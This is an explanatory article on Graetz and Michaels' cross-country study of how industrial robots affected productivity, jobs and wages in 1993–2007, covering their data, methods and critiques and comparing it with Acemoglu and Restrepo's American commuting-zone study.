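# Graetz and Michaels' "Robots at Work" and the cross-country evidence on robots and productivity

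## What did Graetz and Michaels measure, and how?

Industrial robots are programmable machines, often jointed arms, that weld, paint, assemble and carry parts. The economists Georg Graetz of Uppsala University and Guy Michaels of the London School of Economics made the first systematic estimate of how these robots affected productivity across the developed world. They followed 14 industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and compared the industries that took on many robots with those that took on few. They circulated a discussion paper in March 2015 and published a revised version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2018. The main estimate in *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) is that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, meaning real value added per hour worked.

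Graetz and Michaels (2015) report in *Robots at Work* that the share of items on the *New York Times* website containing the word "robots" rose from 0.22% in 1990 to 0.83% in 2010 and 1.76% in 2013. Several widely read authors were predicting that robots would replace a large part of the workforce. Economists had spent two decades estimating how computers affected productivity, but Graetz and Michaels found "almost no systematic empirical evidence" on robots. To supply some, they joined two unrelated databases, a trade body's count of robots and a set of industry accounts called EU KLEMS, and most of the study's strengths and weaknesses come from that join.

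### Which machines count

The trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), collects data on robot deliveries by country, industry and year. It uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition (ISO 8373), under which an industrial robot is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, for use in industrial automation. Writing for the IFR in *World Robotics 2025*, Müller (2025) explains that "automatically controlled" means that the machine runs from a task program rather than a joystick. "Reprogrammable" means that a user can change its motions without altering the mechanism, and "multipurpose" means that it can be adapted to a different application, with alterations to the mechanism if necessary. An axis is a direction in which the machine slides or turns.

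A lot of factory automation fails this test. According to *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022), the IFR excludes conveyors, elevators, and weaving and knitting machines, which do only one job. It also excludes automated storage systems, dedicated equipment for assembling circuit boards, and loaders controlled by the machine tool they serve. It leaves out driverless carts too, except for any robot arms they carry. The IFR counts only robots sold on the open market, so it misses any that manufacturers build for their own plants.

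The robot counts leave out other machinery, so a textile mill could replace half its workers with better looms and still appear in the data as a mill without robots. Jurkat and colleagues suggest reading the counts as a proxy for automation in general, which is reasonable only where robots and other machinery arrive together.

### From deliveries to a stock

Deliveries are a yearly flow, whereas production depends on how many robots are standing in the factory. Graetz and Michaels therefore built a stock for each industry in each country. They started from the IFR's own estimate for 1993, added each year's deliveries, and subtracted 10% a year for wear and obsolescence:

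$$R_t = 0.9\,R_{t-1} + I_t$$

where R is the stock at the end of the year and I the number of robots delivered during it. Economists call this the perpetual inventory method, and EU KLEMS uses a similar procedure for computers.

The IFR instead assumes that every robot works for exactly twelve years and is then taken out of service, so its stock is the sum of the last twelve years' deliveries. Eleven years after 100 robots are delivered, the IFR still counts all 100, while Graetz and Michaels count 31. A year later, the IFR counts none, and Graetz and Michaels count 28.

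Neither the assumed service life nor the 10% depreciation rate rests on much observation. According to Müller, a pilot study that the IFR ran with the United Nations in 2000 pointed to a service life nearer fifteen years, yet cheap recent models may last less than five. Jurkat and colleagues calculated that the IFR's stocks imply yearly depreciation of about 4% for the average country and 7% for the world, so 10% is rather high by comparison. Graetz and Michaels also tried 5% and 15%. The link between robots and productivity held at both rates, though at 15% their plain regression estimate was about a third smaller.

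Both methods share the flaw of counting all robots equally. A small arm counts the same as a large one, and a machine from 2007 counts the same as one from 1993, even if it is much faster or more precise. As a check, Graetz and Michaels also valued the stock at the average American price of a robot in each year, which at least lets the measure reflect changes in what buyers paid.

### Holes in the counts

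The most serious problem is that, for ten of the 17 countries, the IFR did not know which industries the robots went to in the early years and filed them all as "unspecified". The breakdown by industry starts in 1996 for Denmark, in 2001 for South Korea (with a gap the year after), in 2003 for Austria, in 2004 for Belgium, Hungary, the Netherlands and the United States, and in 2006 for Australia, Greece and Ireland. For earlier years, Graetz and Michaels split each country's total according to each industry's average share in the years with a breakdown, through 2011.

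For the American chemical industry, for example, the number of robots in 1993 is the national total multiplied by a share observed between 2004 and 2011. If chemical plants adopted robots late, the method overstates how many they had at the start and so understates how fast they adopted them. For Greece and Ireland, only the last two years of deliveries within the study period come from actual industry data. Jurkat and colleagues found just eight countries with a full industry breakdown since 1993. Seven of them are in the sample (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom), and the eighth is Norway. Graetz and Michaels re-ran their main regressions on those seven alone and still found that robots were associated with higher productivity. This is the most reassuring check available, although it leaves fewer than half the observations.

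Until 2010 the IFR's figures for the United States included Canada and Mexico, so the study divides three countries' robots by American working hours, which overstates American robot use. Before 2004, according to Müller, the North American count covered only member companies of the regional trade association, which understates it. The wider coverage from 2004 may also have made American adoption look faster than it was.

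Even after the imputation, about 16% of deliveries drop out, mainly because they remain "unspecified". The share is far higher in a few small markets, reaching 82% in Australia and 56% in Ireland in 2007. True robot use is therefore somewhat higher than the study's figures throughout.

The sample excludes two very large users of robots, Japan and China. Graetz and Michaels dropped Japan after finding implausible jumps in its series, which the IFR attributed to a change in which machines were counted. Before 2001, the Japanese figures also included dedicated single-purpose robots, which inflated them. China was missing from EU KLEMS, and comparable Chinese accounts began only in 1999. Leaving out China matters less in a study of 1993–2007 than it would now. China held 43% of the world's industrial robots in 2024, according to the IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*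 (2025), and installed 59% of the new ones in 2025, according to Popa (2026) in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*.

### Matching robots to output and hours

EU KLEMS records output, hours, capital, wages and prices by country, industry and year. It divides an economy into 28 industries, but the IFR classifies industries differently. Graetz and Michaels could match 14 industries across the two sources: most of manufacturing, plus agriculture, mining, utilities, construction, and education with research. These made up just under a third of the average economy. The match is imperfect because, for instance, the IFR groups research and development with education, while EU KLEMS groups it with business services.

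Graetz and Michaels studied 14 industries in 17 countries (the United States, South Korea, Australia and 14 in Europe), which gave them 238 country-industry cells, such as German chemicals or Spanish food products. For each cell they computed robot density, the number of robots per million hours worked. The IFR divides by the number of workers instead, but hours per worker may differ widely between countries. They then compared the change in density between 1993 and 2007 with the changes over the same period in the logarithms of value added, hours worked, and value added per hour.

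Each country-industry cell supplies one observation, its change over the whole period. Graetz and Michaels were interested in slow trends, so year-to-year movements would have added more noise than information. The averages and regressions weight each industry by its share of its country's hours worked in 1993 and give every country equal weight, so Greece counts as much as the United States.

The study period starts in 1993 because the IFR series does. The robot counts ran to 2011, but the period ends in 2007 because EU KLEMS coverage became very patchy after that and because ending there keeps the financial crisis out of the results. The study therefore describes an early phase, when robots made up about 2.25% of the capital stock in the industries that used them.

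### Where the robots went

Average robot density rose from 0.58 robots per million hours worked in 1993 to 1.48 in 2007. Roughly 550 full-time employees work a million hours in a year, so the 2007 figure is about 27 robots per 10,000 workers. Germany had the highest density at the start (1.71) and the largest increase (2.73), followed by Denmark and Italy. Greece and Ireland began with almost none.

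Differences between industries were much larger than differences between countries, as the averages that Graetz and Michaels report for each industry make plain:

| Industry | Robots per million hours, 1993 | Change, 1993–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport equipment | 5.36 | +8.07 |
| Chemicals | 1.16 | +3.33 |
| Metal | 2.37 | +1.67 |
| Electronics | 0.95 | +1.32 |
| Food products | 0.34 | +1.21 |
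| Wood products | 0.77 | +0.84 |
| Other mineral products | 0.34 | +0.81 |
| Textiles | 0.12 | +0.30 |
| Mining | 0.07 | +0.29 |
| Paper | 0.06 | +0.14 |
| Education, research | 0.02 | +0.06 |
| Agriculture | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Construction | 0.01 | +0.02 |
| Utilities | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Falling prices are the natural explanation for the overall rise. The IFR tracked list prices in six countries (the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom). Between 1990 and 2005 these prices roughly halved, and quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80%. The quality adjustment depends on assumptions about what the improved features would have cost to build in 1990. The IFR also ran no annual surveys of robot characteristics between 1991 and 1998, and imputed the data for those years. The quality-adjusted fall for 1993–2005, around 50%, therefore starts from an imputed value.

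These prices also cover only the robot itself, which the IFR estimates is about a third of the cost of a working installation. Software, computers and peripherals make up the rest, so the total cost of putting a robot to work may have fallen by less.

### Ranks instead of counts

The data are more lopsided than the table shows. Across the 238 cells, the median change in density was about 0.02 robots per million hours, and the largest was 28. When Graetz and Michaels sorted the cells into quarters by change in density, the average change was slightly negative in the bottom quarter, 0.012 in the second, 0.13 in the third and 3.5 in the top.

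With numbers like these, the slope of an ordinary regression on the change in density depends mainly on how a few car industries compare with all the other cells. Graetz and Michaels plotted productivity growth against the change in density and found a poor fit. When they replaced each cell's change with its percentile rank among all cells, the points scattered evenly around a straight line, and they made the rank their main measure of robot adoption. An estimated effect in the study is therefore usually the difference between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked cells.

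Ranks limit the influence of outliers but discard the size of the differences between cells. Moving from the average cell in the second quarter to the average cell in the third means about 0.12 more robots per million hours, while moving from the third to the top quarter means about 3.3 more. On the percentile scale, both are steps of roughly 25 points. Graetz and Michaels acknowledged that their theory, if anything, supported using the raw change in density. They chose ranks because ranks fitted the data, and later critics have challenged this choice.

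### Why some industries adopt more

Robot prices fell for everyone, so price alone cannot explain why carmakers bought thousands of robots and builders bought almost none. For the journal version, Graetz and Michaels modelled the decision to buy robots. The new model starts from tasks, whereas the 2015 paper treated robots and labour as two substitutable inputs.

A firm makes its product by carrying out many tasks. People can do all of them, and robots can do a share α. Before using any robots, the firm must pay a fixed cost, which one can think of as the cost of redesigning the production line. It then rents robots at a price ρ, measured in units of the wage, so ρ = 0.8 means a robot costs 80% as much as the labour it replaces. If ρ is below 1, a firm that has paid the fixed cost will give robots every task they can do.

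How many robots that takes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, the firm needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and cheaper robots don't change the mix. The higher σ is, the more the firm leans on whichever tasks have become cheap. A task that costs ρ gets used ρ to the power −σ times as much as one that costs a full wage. With a share α of tasks going to robots and 1 − α staying with people, the ratio of robots to labour is

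$$\frac{R}{L} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\rho^{-\sigma}$$

Suppose σ is 0.5 and ρ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. (The price data suggest a steeper fall, since list prices halved while wages in the six countries rose by 58%, cutting the price of a robot relative to wages by about two thirds.) In an industry where robots can do a fifth of the tasks, the ratio of robots to labour rises from about 0.28 to 0.40. Where they can do two fifths, it rises from about 0.75 to 1.05. Both ratios rise by 41%, but the second industry adds more than twice as many robots per unit of labour. Since the study measures the absolute change in density, the model predicts more adoption in industries where robots can do more of the work.

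The fixed cost widens the gap between the two industries. With the same numbers, and before counting the fixed cost, robots would cut production costs by about 4% in the first industry and 8% in the second at the old price (ρ = 0.8), and by 14% and 27% at the new price (ρ = 0.4). If redesigning the line costs the equivalent of 20% of production costs, neither industry adopts robots at the old price, and only the second does at the new one. Its robot ratio then jumps from zero to 1.05, while the first industry's stays at zero. We would therefore expect many cells with almost no robots and a few with a great many, which is the pattern in the IFR counts.

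The formula covers only the mix of robots and labour. Whether an industry that adopts robots ends up with more or fewer workers also depends on how strongly its customers respond to lower prices. No one can observe α directly, so Graetz and Michaels approximated it with two measures of the work that American industries did in 1980, before robots were common. They used these measures as outside predictors of which industries would adopt robots.

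## Did robots raise productivity, and by how much?

In almost every comparison Graetz and Michaels ran, industries that adopted more robots also had faster labour productivity growth. It is harder to say how much of that growth the robots caused. The published figure of 0.36 percentage points a year comes from one of the smaller estimates but still depends heavily on how one measures adoption.

### The main regression

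For industry i in country c, Graetz and Michaels estimated

$$\Delta \ln\left(\frac{VA}{H}\right)_{ci} = \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 A_{ci} + \gamma_3 X_{ci} + \varepsilon_{ci}$$

The left-hand side is the change in the logarithm of real value added per hour between 1993 and 2007. A is the cell's percentile rank in robot adoption divided by 100, so it runs from 0 to 1. X stands for the control variables and ε for what the other terms don't explain. The coefficient γ₂ is therefore the gap in productivity growth between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked cells.

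In the plain regression (OLS) with country fixed effects, which remove each country's average growth, that gap is 0.57, or 4.1 percentage points a year over 14 years. At that rate, productivity in the top cell would have grown by about 77% relative to the bottom one over the whole period. Between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the gap is half as large, about 2 points a year.

Without the country fixed effects, the estimate is only 0.36, because some countries grew quickly for reasons unrelated to robots. Productivity rose by 0.56 log points in Hungary, which had hardly any robots, but by 0.17 in Italy and 0.13 in Spain, which bought many.

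The estimate might also partly reflect investment in general, if industries that bought more robots also invested more in other things. When Graetz and Michaels controlled for capital and for information and communication technology (ICT) in the 2018 article, the estimate rose to 0.66. In a stricter test in the 2015 paper, which also controls for changes in workers' skills and wages, it fell to 0.37. But firms may change whom they hire because they have bought robots, so controlling for skills and wages can remove part of the robots' effect.

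The most demanding version adds industry fixed effects. These remove whatever an industry has in common across all countries, so the regression no longer compares chemicals with construction. It compares German chemicals with Spanish chemicals, after allowing for how Germany and Spain did overall. The estimate falls to 0.35. The 2015 paper gives the estimates with their standard errors, which indicate how far chance alone could move them:

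| Method and controls | Labour productivity | Real value added |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, no controls | 0.359 (0.106) | 0.336 (0.117) |
| OLS, country fixed effects | 0.572 (0.118) | 0.602 (0.121) |
| OLS, country and industry fixed effects | 0.352 (0.144) | 0.358 (0.144) |
| 2SLS with replaceable hours, country fixed effects | 0.873 (0.157) | 0.607 (0.143) |

The estimate of 0.35 holds only when robot adoption is measured as a rank. Graetz and Michaels tried three other measures: the raw change in robot density, its logarithm (after adding one), and the value of robot services relative to the wage bill. All three were associated with higher productivity when the regression included only country fixed effects. Adding industry fixed effects made the estimates small and imprecise.

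Graetz and Michaels also sorted the cells into quarters by robot adoption. With country fixed effects, productivity rose by 0.12 log points more in the second quarter than in the bottom one, by 0.20 more in the third and by 0.45 more in the top. The third quarter's gain exceeded the second's by 0.08 log points, with 0.12 more robots per million hours. The top quarter's gain exceeded the third's by 0.25, but with 3.3 more robots per million hours, so the extra gain per robot was about a ninth as large. They took this as a sign of congestion, or diminishing returns, and warned that adding ever more robots would not be a panacea for growth. With industry fixed effects, the top quarter did no better than the third (0.18 against 0.19).

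### Why OLS may mislead

The robot counts contain a lot of error, since the early breakdown by industry is imputed for ten countries. Random error in an explanatory variable biases its coefficient towards zero, and the bias is larger in a regression on changes than in one on levels. OLS would then understate the effect of robots.

Reverse causality would usually make robots' effect on productivity look larger than it is. An industry that is already growing has the money and the reason to buy robots, and robot makers may aim their products at industries they expect to grow.

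Errors in measuring hours worked could also bias the estimates, because hours are the denominator of both productivity and robot density. If statisticians overcount an industry's hours in 2007, both its productivity and its density look too low, and such errors create a positive correlation even if robots have no effect on productivity. The regressions for value added provide a check because their outcome variable does not contain hours. Their OLS coefficients are almost the same as those for productivity, so this problem probably matters little.

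### Building the instruments

An instrument is a variable that predicts how many robots an industry adopted and has no other connection with its later productivity growth. Two-stage least squares (2SLS) first predicts adoption from the instrument and then relates productivity growth to the predicted adoption. This removes both adoption caused by a local boom and errors in the robot counts, provided that neither is correlated with the instrument.

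Graetz and Michaels built their first instrument, replaceable hours, from job titles. They took the IFR's list of robot applications, such as welding, assembling and processing, and marked an occupation in the 2000 US census as replaceable if its name contained one of them. (Job titles in older censuses matched the list less well.) They then carried the marks over to the 1990 occupational codes, which also work with the 1980 census, and counted a 1990 occupation as replaceable if at least one of its 2000 counterparts was. Finally, they used the 1980 census to calculate what share of each industry's hours came from replaceable occupations.

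This measure is crude, since it counts an occupation in full even if robots can do only part of the job. It also involves some hindsight, because the list of applications dates from 2012, when people already knew what robots were good for.

The second instrument, reaching and handling, is based on tasks rather than job titles. Industrial robots mostly reach for objects and handle them, so Graetz and Michaels measured how much an industry's 1980 occupations required these two tasks relative to other physical tasks. The comparison matters because builders and farm workers also do a lot of manual work, and robots have replaced very little of it. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) later advised caution with the reaching and handling instrument after finding that its relationship with robot adoption changes direction.

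Since both instruments describe American jobs in 1980, a boom in, say, the Swedish paper industry in the 1990s cannot have affected them.

### What the instruments add

The 2SLS estimate for replaceable hours is the ratio of a difference in productivity growth to a difference in robot adoption. An industry with 10 percentage points more replaceable hours in 1980 ranked 13.2 percentile points higher on adoption, and its productivity rose by 0.115 log points more. Dividing 0.115 by 0.132 gives 0.87 log points of additional productivity growth for a move from the bottom of the adoption ranking to the top. The first-stage F statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts adoption, is 153. Economists usually start to worry that an instrument is weak when this statistic is below 10.

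The 2SLS estimate is about 50% larger than the OLS estimate of 0.57. Graetz and Michaels considered this plausible given the measurement error in the robot counts. But measurement error should also have weakened the OLS estimate for value added, which is almost the same as the 2SLS estimate (0.602 and 0.607). Growth in log productivity is growth in log value added minus growth in log hours, and nearly all of the increase comes from hours, where the estimated effect goes from 0.03 with OLS to −0.27 with 2SLS. Measurement error alone does not explain that pattern. Perhaps OLS hides a fall in hours because growing industries buy robots, or perhaps industries with many replaceable jobs were also shedding labour for other reasons.

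The 2015 paper uses two other instruments. One is the cell's robot density in 1993, and the other combines an industry's density worldwide in 1993 with the country's overall increase in robots. The resulting estimates are 0.81 and 0.68, again above the OLS estimate. But an industry that already had many robots in 1993 may well have differed in other ways, so these instruments provide weaker evidence than measures from before robots were common.

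In the 2015 appendix, Graetz and Michaels left out the three industries that sell little abroad (construction, utilities, and education and research), and the 2SLS estimate for productivity fell from 0.87 to 0.15, with a standard error of 0.12. The estimate for value added rose, but the one for hours rose too, from −0.27 to 0.62. Much of the 2SLS result for productivity therefore comes from comparing factories, mines and farms with building sites, power stations and schools, which had almost no robots and differ from the rest in many other ways. The OLS estimate with industry fixed effects barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.33.

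The instruments cannot be used together with industry fixed effects. Each instrument has one value per industry, the same in all 17 countries, and the fixed effects absorb everything that is constant within an industry, so the instrument has no variation left to predict adoption. The two alternative instruments from 2015 vary between countries, but they had little predictive power once industry fixed effects were included. We therefore have to choose between an estimate that deals with reverse causality and one that deals with permanent differences between industries.

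### Placebo tests

The instruments would be misleading if productivity in industries with many replaceable jobs would have grown at a different rate even without robots. To test this, Graetz and Michaels looked for places that had no robots, where the share of replaceable hours should have had no effect. In the full sample, regressing productivity growth on that share gives a coefficient of 1.15, with a standard error of 0.21. They compared this with the coefficients for two groups of cells.

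The larger group is the 72 cells that had no robots in 1993. Their productivity growth between 1979 and 1993 had no visible relationship with replaceable hours (a coefficient of −0.13). Between 1993 and 2007, when some of them began to adopt robots, the coefficient was 0.91. The other group is the 27 cells that still had no robots in 2007, and their coefficient for 1993–2007 was −0.29.

These placebo results are consistent with robots raising productivity, but the samples are too small to settle much. The standard errors are 0.56 for the early period, 0.61 for the later one and 1.03 for the 27 cells. Formal tests do reject equality between each placebo estimate and the full-sample figure, with p-values of about 0.02. The most informative comparison is between the same 72 cells before and after 1993. The difference is about 1.0, with a standard error of roughly 0.8 assuming the two estimates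 are independent, so chance could easily produce it. Cells that had no robots by 1993, or even by 2007, may also be unusual in other respects, as Graetz and Michaels acknowledged.

Controlling for earlier growth gives a more precise test because it uses nearly the whole sample. When Graetz and Michaels added each cell's growth in value added and hours from 1979 to 1993, the 2SLS estimate fell from 0.88 to 0.67 and remained precise. Past trends account for perhaps a quarter of the original estimate. Neither test can rule out the influence of something that began after 1993 and affected the same industries, such as the spread of automated machinery that the IFR does not count as robots.

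### Costs and prices

A firm can raise output per hour by spending heavily on machines, without becoming more efficient. Total factor productivity (TFP) allows for this by subtracting the contribution of measured capital as well as labour. In the 2018 article, the effect of robots on TFP is about two thirds of the effect on labour productivity. The 2015 estimates, for the 13 countries with the necessary data, are 0.43 with OLS and 0.66 with 2SLS. Graetz and Michaels concluded that robots brought large gains at a fairly low cost. Some of the measured TFP gain may still come from capital, because improvements in robots that the capital accounts miss are counted as TFP.

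Graetz and Michaels also found that output prices fell in the industries that adopted robots, by about as much as TFP rose. This is what one would expect in a competitive market. If a firm needs 10% less labour and capital for each unit, its unit costs fall by roughly 10%, and competition forces its price down by a similar amount. Buyers, both households and other firms, would gain most, and the owners of the robots would keep relatively little.

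However, the price and productivity results are not independent. Statisticians calculate real value added by adjusting its money value for price changes, so an index that exaggerates a fall in prices also exaggerates the rise in productivity. Electronics would be the most likely source of this error, since its measured productivity roughly tripled over the period, but the productivity results hold when it is excluded.

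### From the regression to 0.36 points a year

To estimate the effect on whole economies, Graetz and Michaels calculated how much productivity would have grown if robot densities had stayed at their 1993 levels. They used the OLS coefficient with industry fixed effects, 0.352, because it was lower than the 2SLS estimates and therefore conservative. For each cell, they multiplied 0.352 by the difference between its actual rank and the rank at which density did not change, then subtracted the result from the cell's growth in log productivity.

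A distance of 49 percentile points, for example, gives 0.49 × 0.352 = 0.172 log points, so productivity in 2007 would have been 15.8% lower. This is also the average loss Graetz and Michaels calculated for the robot-using industries. Those industries made up about a third of the economy, and they assumed that the rest used no robots (the industries they left out took about 0.5% of robot deliveries in 2007). The loss for the whole economy is then 5.1%, or 0.36 percentage points a year over 14 years, which they put at about 15% of productivity growth.

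Some versions of the paper give 0.37 instead of 0.36, an unimportant difference. The same calculation for value added yields a loss of 5.2%, or 0.37 points a year, and the 2015 paper reports 0.37 for GDP and 0.36 for labour productivity. The abstract of Graetz and Michaels' accepted manuscript gives 0.37 for labour productivity, but the published abstract gives 0.36.

The choice of coefficient matters far more. The same steps would give roughly 0.8 points a year with the 2SLS estimate of 0.87, but much less with raw robot density in place of ranks. The OLS coefficient on density with country fixed effects is 0.032 per robot, and average density rose by 0.90, so productivity in the robot-using industries would have been about 3% lower without the extra robots. That is around 0.07 points a year for the whole economy.

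The country results show where the ranks cause trouble. Here are some of the losses in the 2015 appendix, next to the increases in density:

| Country | Increase in robots per million hours | Productivity loss, robot-using industries | Productivity loss, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.73 | 22.9% | 6.9% |
| South Korea | 1.31 | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| United States | 0.97 | 13.6% | 3.6% |
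| Ireland | 0.10 | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Hungary | 0.08 | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Greece | 0.03 | 11.2% | 3.3% |

Greece added about one robot for every 18,000 full-time workers in these industries. It is very hard to believe that this made them 11% more productive, or that robots did nearly as much for the Greek economy as for the American one. The ranks produce this result because a few robots can move an industry from near zero far up the ranking. Since every country counts equally in the average, these cases push up the headline figure. A straight line in robot counts has the opposite bias if returns diminish, because it understates the effect of an industry's first robots. The truth may lie between 0.07 and 0.36, but we cannot tell where from these regressions.

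Graetz and Michaels also cautioned that the calculation ignores spillovers between industries. Cheaper car parts or packaging may raise productivity in industries that have no robots, and a comparison between industries would then understate the total gain. But if highly automated plants grow by taking business from rivals elsewhere, the comparison counts the rivals' losses as part of the gain.

### Steam, computers and payback times

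Graetz and Michaels compared robots with two earlier technologies. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added around 0.35 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1850 and 1910, about the same rate as robots but for some four times as long. Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, who worked on EU KLEMS, put the contribution of ICT between 1995 and 2005 at 0.6 points a year in the European Union and 1.0 in the United States. But firms used far more ICT than robots. Graetz and Michaels estimated that the services of ICT capital were worth at least five times as much as those of robots, even after allowing for the software and installation that robots need.

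These comparisons mix two methods. The figures for steam and ICT come from growth accounting, which typically multiplies an input's growth by its share of income and so assumes that the input contributes what it costs. Robots provided about 0.64% of all capital services, or roughly 2% with software and installation. If capital earns a third of income, robots' share of income is about 0.6%. Robot density grew by around 7% a year, so growth accounting would put robots' contribution at only about 0.04 percentage points a year. The estimate of 0.36 implies that robots contributed eight or nine times what firms paid for them.

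Returns of eight times a robot's annual cost are possible if robots pay for themselves very quickly. Graetz and Michaels assumed that a robot costs 15% of its price each year in depreciation and interest, so a robot with that return would recover its price in about ten months. In their 2018 article, they looked at 24 case studies of firms that had bought robot arms from Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, and found payback times of 2 to 18 months.

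Ten months is well within that range, but the manufacturer, Universal Robots, supplied the cases and had little reason to include disappointed customers. It also advertises an average payback of six months. The company sold its first arm in 2008, so the 24 firms provide no evidence on the returns to robots between 1993 and 2007.

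## What happened to jobs and wages, and why did Acemoglu and Restrepo find losses?

An industry that produces more per hour needs fewer workers for the same output, so it keeps its workforce only if it sells more. Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect of robots on total hours worked. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used the same IFR data in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) and found that robots reduced both employment and wages in the United States. The results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Graetz and Michaels' estimates for hours are so imprecise.

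### When cheaper robots raise employment

In Graetz and Michaels' model, cheaper robots push employment in two directions. Firms give more of the work to robots, but their costs and prices also fall, so customers buy more. The outcome depends on how readily firms switch between tasks (σ) and how readily consumers switch between the products of different industries (ε). If robots do a share α of the tasks, and wages and the rest of the economy stay as they were, hours worked in the industry are proportional to

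$$L \propto (1-\alpha)\,P^{\,\sigma-\varepsilon}$$

where P is the industry's unit cost relative to a world without robots. Cheaper robots lower P. If ε is larger than σ, the exponent is negative and a lower P means more hours. If ε is smaller, hours fall.

In the earlier example, robots can do two fifths of an industry's tasks and σ is 0.5. When the price of a robot falls from 80% to 40% of the wage, P falls from 0.92 to 0.73. Hours then rise by about 12% if ε is 1, but fall by about 7% if ε is 0.2.

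Those figures apply to an industry that already uses robots. An industry that buys its first robots at the lower price also gives them two fifths of its tasks, and its hours fall by about 30% even with ε at 1. Employment can therefore rise only if ε exceeds σ, and even then it may not rise when robots take over new tasks.

ε also depends on what is being compared. Few people will buy a car instead of a house because cars get cheaper, so ε between carmaking and construction is probably small. But buyers may readily switch from a Spanish car to a cheaper German one, so ε between the two countries' carmakers may be larger. The same robots could therefore reduce an industry's employment relative to other industries at home and raise it relative to the same industry abroad.

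### Total hours

The 2015 estimates for workers are below, with standard errors in brackets. They include country fixed effects and, as before, compare the highest-ranked cell with the lowest-ranked. All are in log points except the labour share.

| Outcome | OLS | 2SLS |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 0.030 (0.099) | −0.266 (0.155) |
| High-skilled hours | 0.179 (0.102) | 0.035 (0.168) |
| Middle-skilled hours | −0.051 (0.082) | −0.259 (0.118) |
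| Low-skilled hours | −0.129 (0.097) | −0.431 (0.146) |
| Average wage | 0.045 (0.012) | 0.070 (0.016) |
| Labour share of income | −0.061 (0.058) | −0.134 (0.089) |

The 2SLS estimate for total hours has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.57 to 0.04. Relative to the cell with the least robot adoption, hours in the cell with the most could have fallen by 43% or risen by 4%. The effect is not statistically significant, but the data cannot rule out a very large loss. The OLS interval, −0.16 to 0.22, is also wide.

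The result also depends on which industries with few robots serve as the comparison. Among those industries, hours fell by 0.33 log points in agriculture but rose by 0.30 in construction and 0.22 in education. When Graetz and Michaels dropped agriculture, both the OLS and 2SLS estimates for hours became significantly negative, although the OLS result weakened when they added industry fixed effects. When they dropped construction, education and utilities, the 2SLS estimate was positive. Because the estimate changes sign so easily, we can learn little from it about whether robots destroyed jobs overall.

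### Skills and pay

The 2SLS estimates by skill point to losses for workers with less schooling. Low-skilled hours fell by 35% in the highest-ranked cell relative to the lowest, and middle-skilled hours by 23%, while high-skilled hours barely changed. This differs from the usual finding that computers mainly displaced middle-skilled workers. The OLS estimates follow the same order across skill groups, but the losses are much smaller and not statistically significant.

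Graetz and Michaels narrowed this claim in their 2018 article. They reported each group's share of total hours, and only the low-skilled share clearly fell. A falling share is weaker evidence of harm, since a group's share can shrink while its hours stay the same.

Average wages rose in industries that adopted robots, but only by about 8% of the productivity gain with either method. Most of the rest went to buyers through lower prices. OLS productivity rose by 0.57 log points, but if prices fell by as much as TFP rose (0.43), the money value of an hour's output rose by only 0.14. Wages rose by 0.045, which would lower labour's share of the industry's income by around six percentage points if it started near two thirds. The direct OLS estimate of the fall is also about six points, but its standard error is nearly as large.

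Even this modest wage gain may overstate what individual workers received. If an industry sheds its lowest-paid workers, its average wage rises even if nobody gets a raise. Later re-analysis also found that the wage result reverses in a restricted sample.

### The American study

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places instead of industries. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties that approximate local labour markets. Since nobody had counted robots zone by zone, they calculated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries:

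$$\text{Exposure}_c = \sum_i \ell_{ci} \times \text{APR}_i$$

Here ℓ is industry i's share of employment in zone c, and APR ("adjusted penetration of robots") is the increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry, minus the part that matched the industry's output growth. If a fifth of a zone's jobs were in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers, and the zone's other industries added none, the zone's exposure would be 4.

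American firms may buy robots because of problems that would have eliminated jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of carmakers automating in response to wage pressure from unions. They therefore built an instrument that combines each commuting zone's employment mix in 1970 with robot adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. If the same industries adopted robots in Europe, better technology is a more likely reason for the adoption than a problem specific to the United States.

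One more robot per thousand workers, roughly the American increase from 1993 to 2007, lowered a zone's private employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The standard errors are 0.09 and 0.15. Since one robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 per thousand people, this comes to roughly six lost jobs per robot. In an earlier working paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) estimated smaller declines of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in the employment rate and 0.25% to 0.5% in wages.

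About three quarters of the people who lost work or failed to find it left the labour force. The losses were heaviest among blue-collar workers such as machinists, assemblers and welders. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised that no education group gained, not even people with postgraduate degrees.

The exposed zones had not already been in decline. Their employment rates moved much like those of other zones between 1970 and 1990, and the later losses remained when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for Chinese imports, computers and other capital. The car industry is a bigger worry, because its share of local employment explains 67% of the differences in exposure. Anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could look like an effect of robots. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo separated robots in carmaking from robots in other industries, a robot of either kind had a similar effect on employment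 (−0.46 points in carmaking and −0.37 in other industries), and the second estimate is significant on its own.

### From local losses to national ones

A local comparison cannot show the national effect, because robots in Detroit also make cars cheaper for people in Omaha. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to allow for this. This adjustment roughly halves the estimated losses. One more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42%. They advised more caution about these figures than about the local ones.

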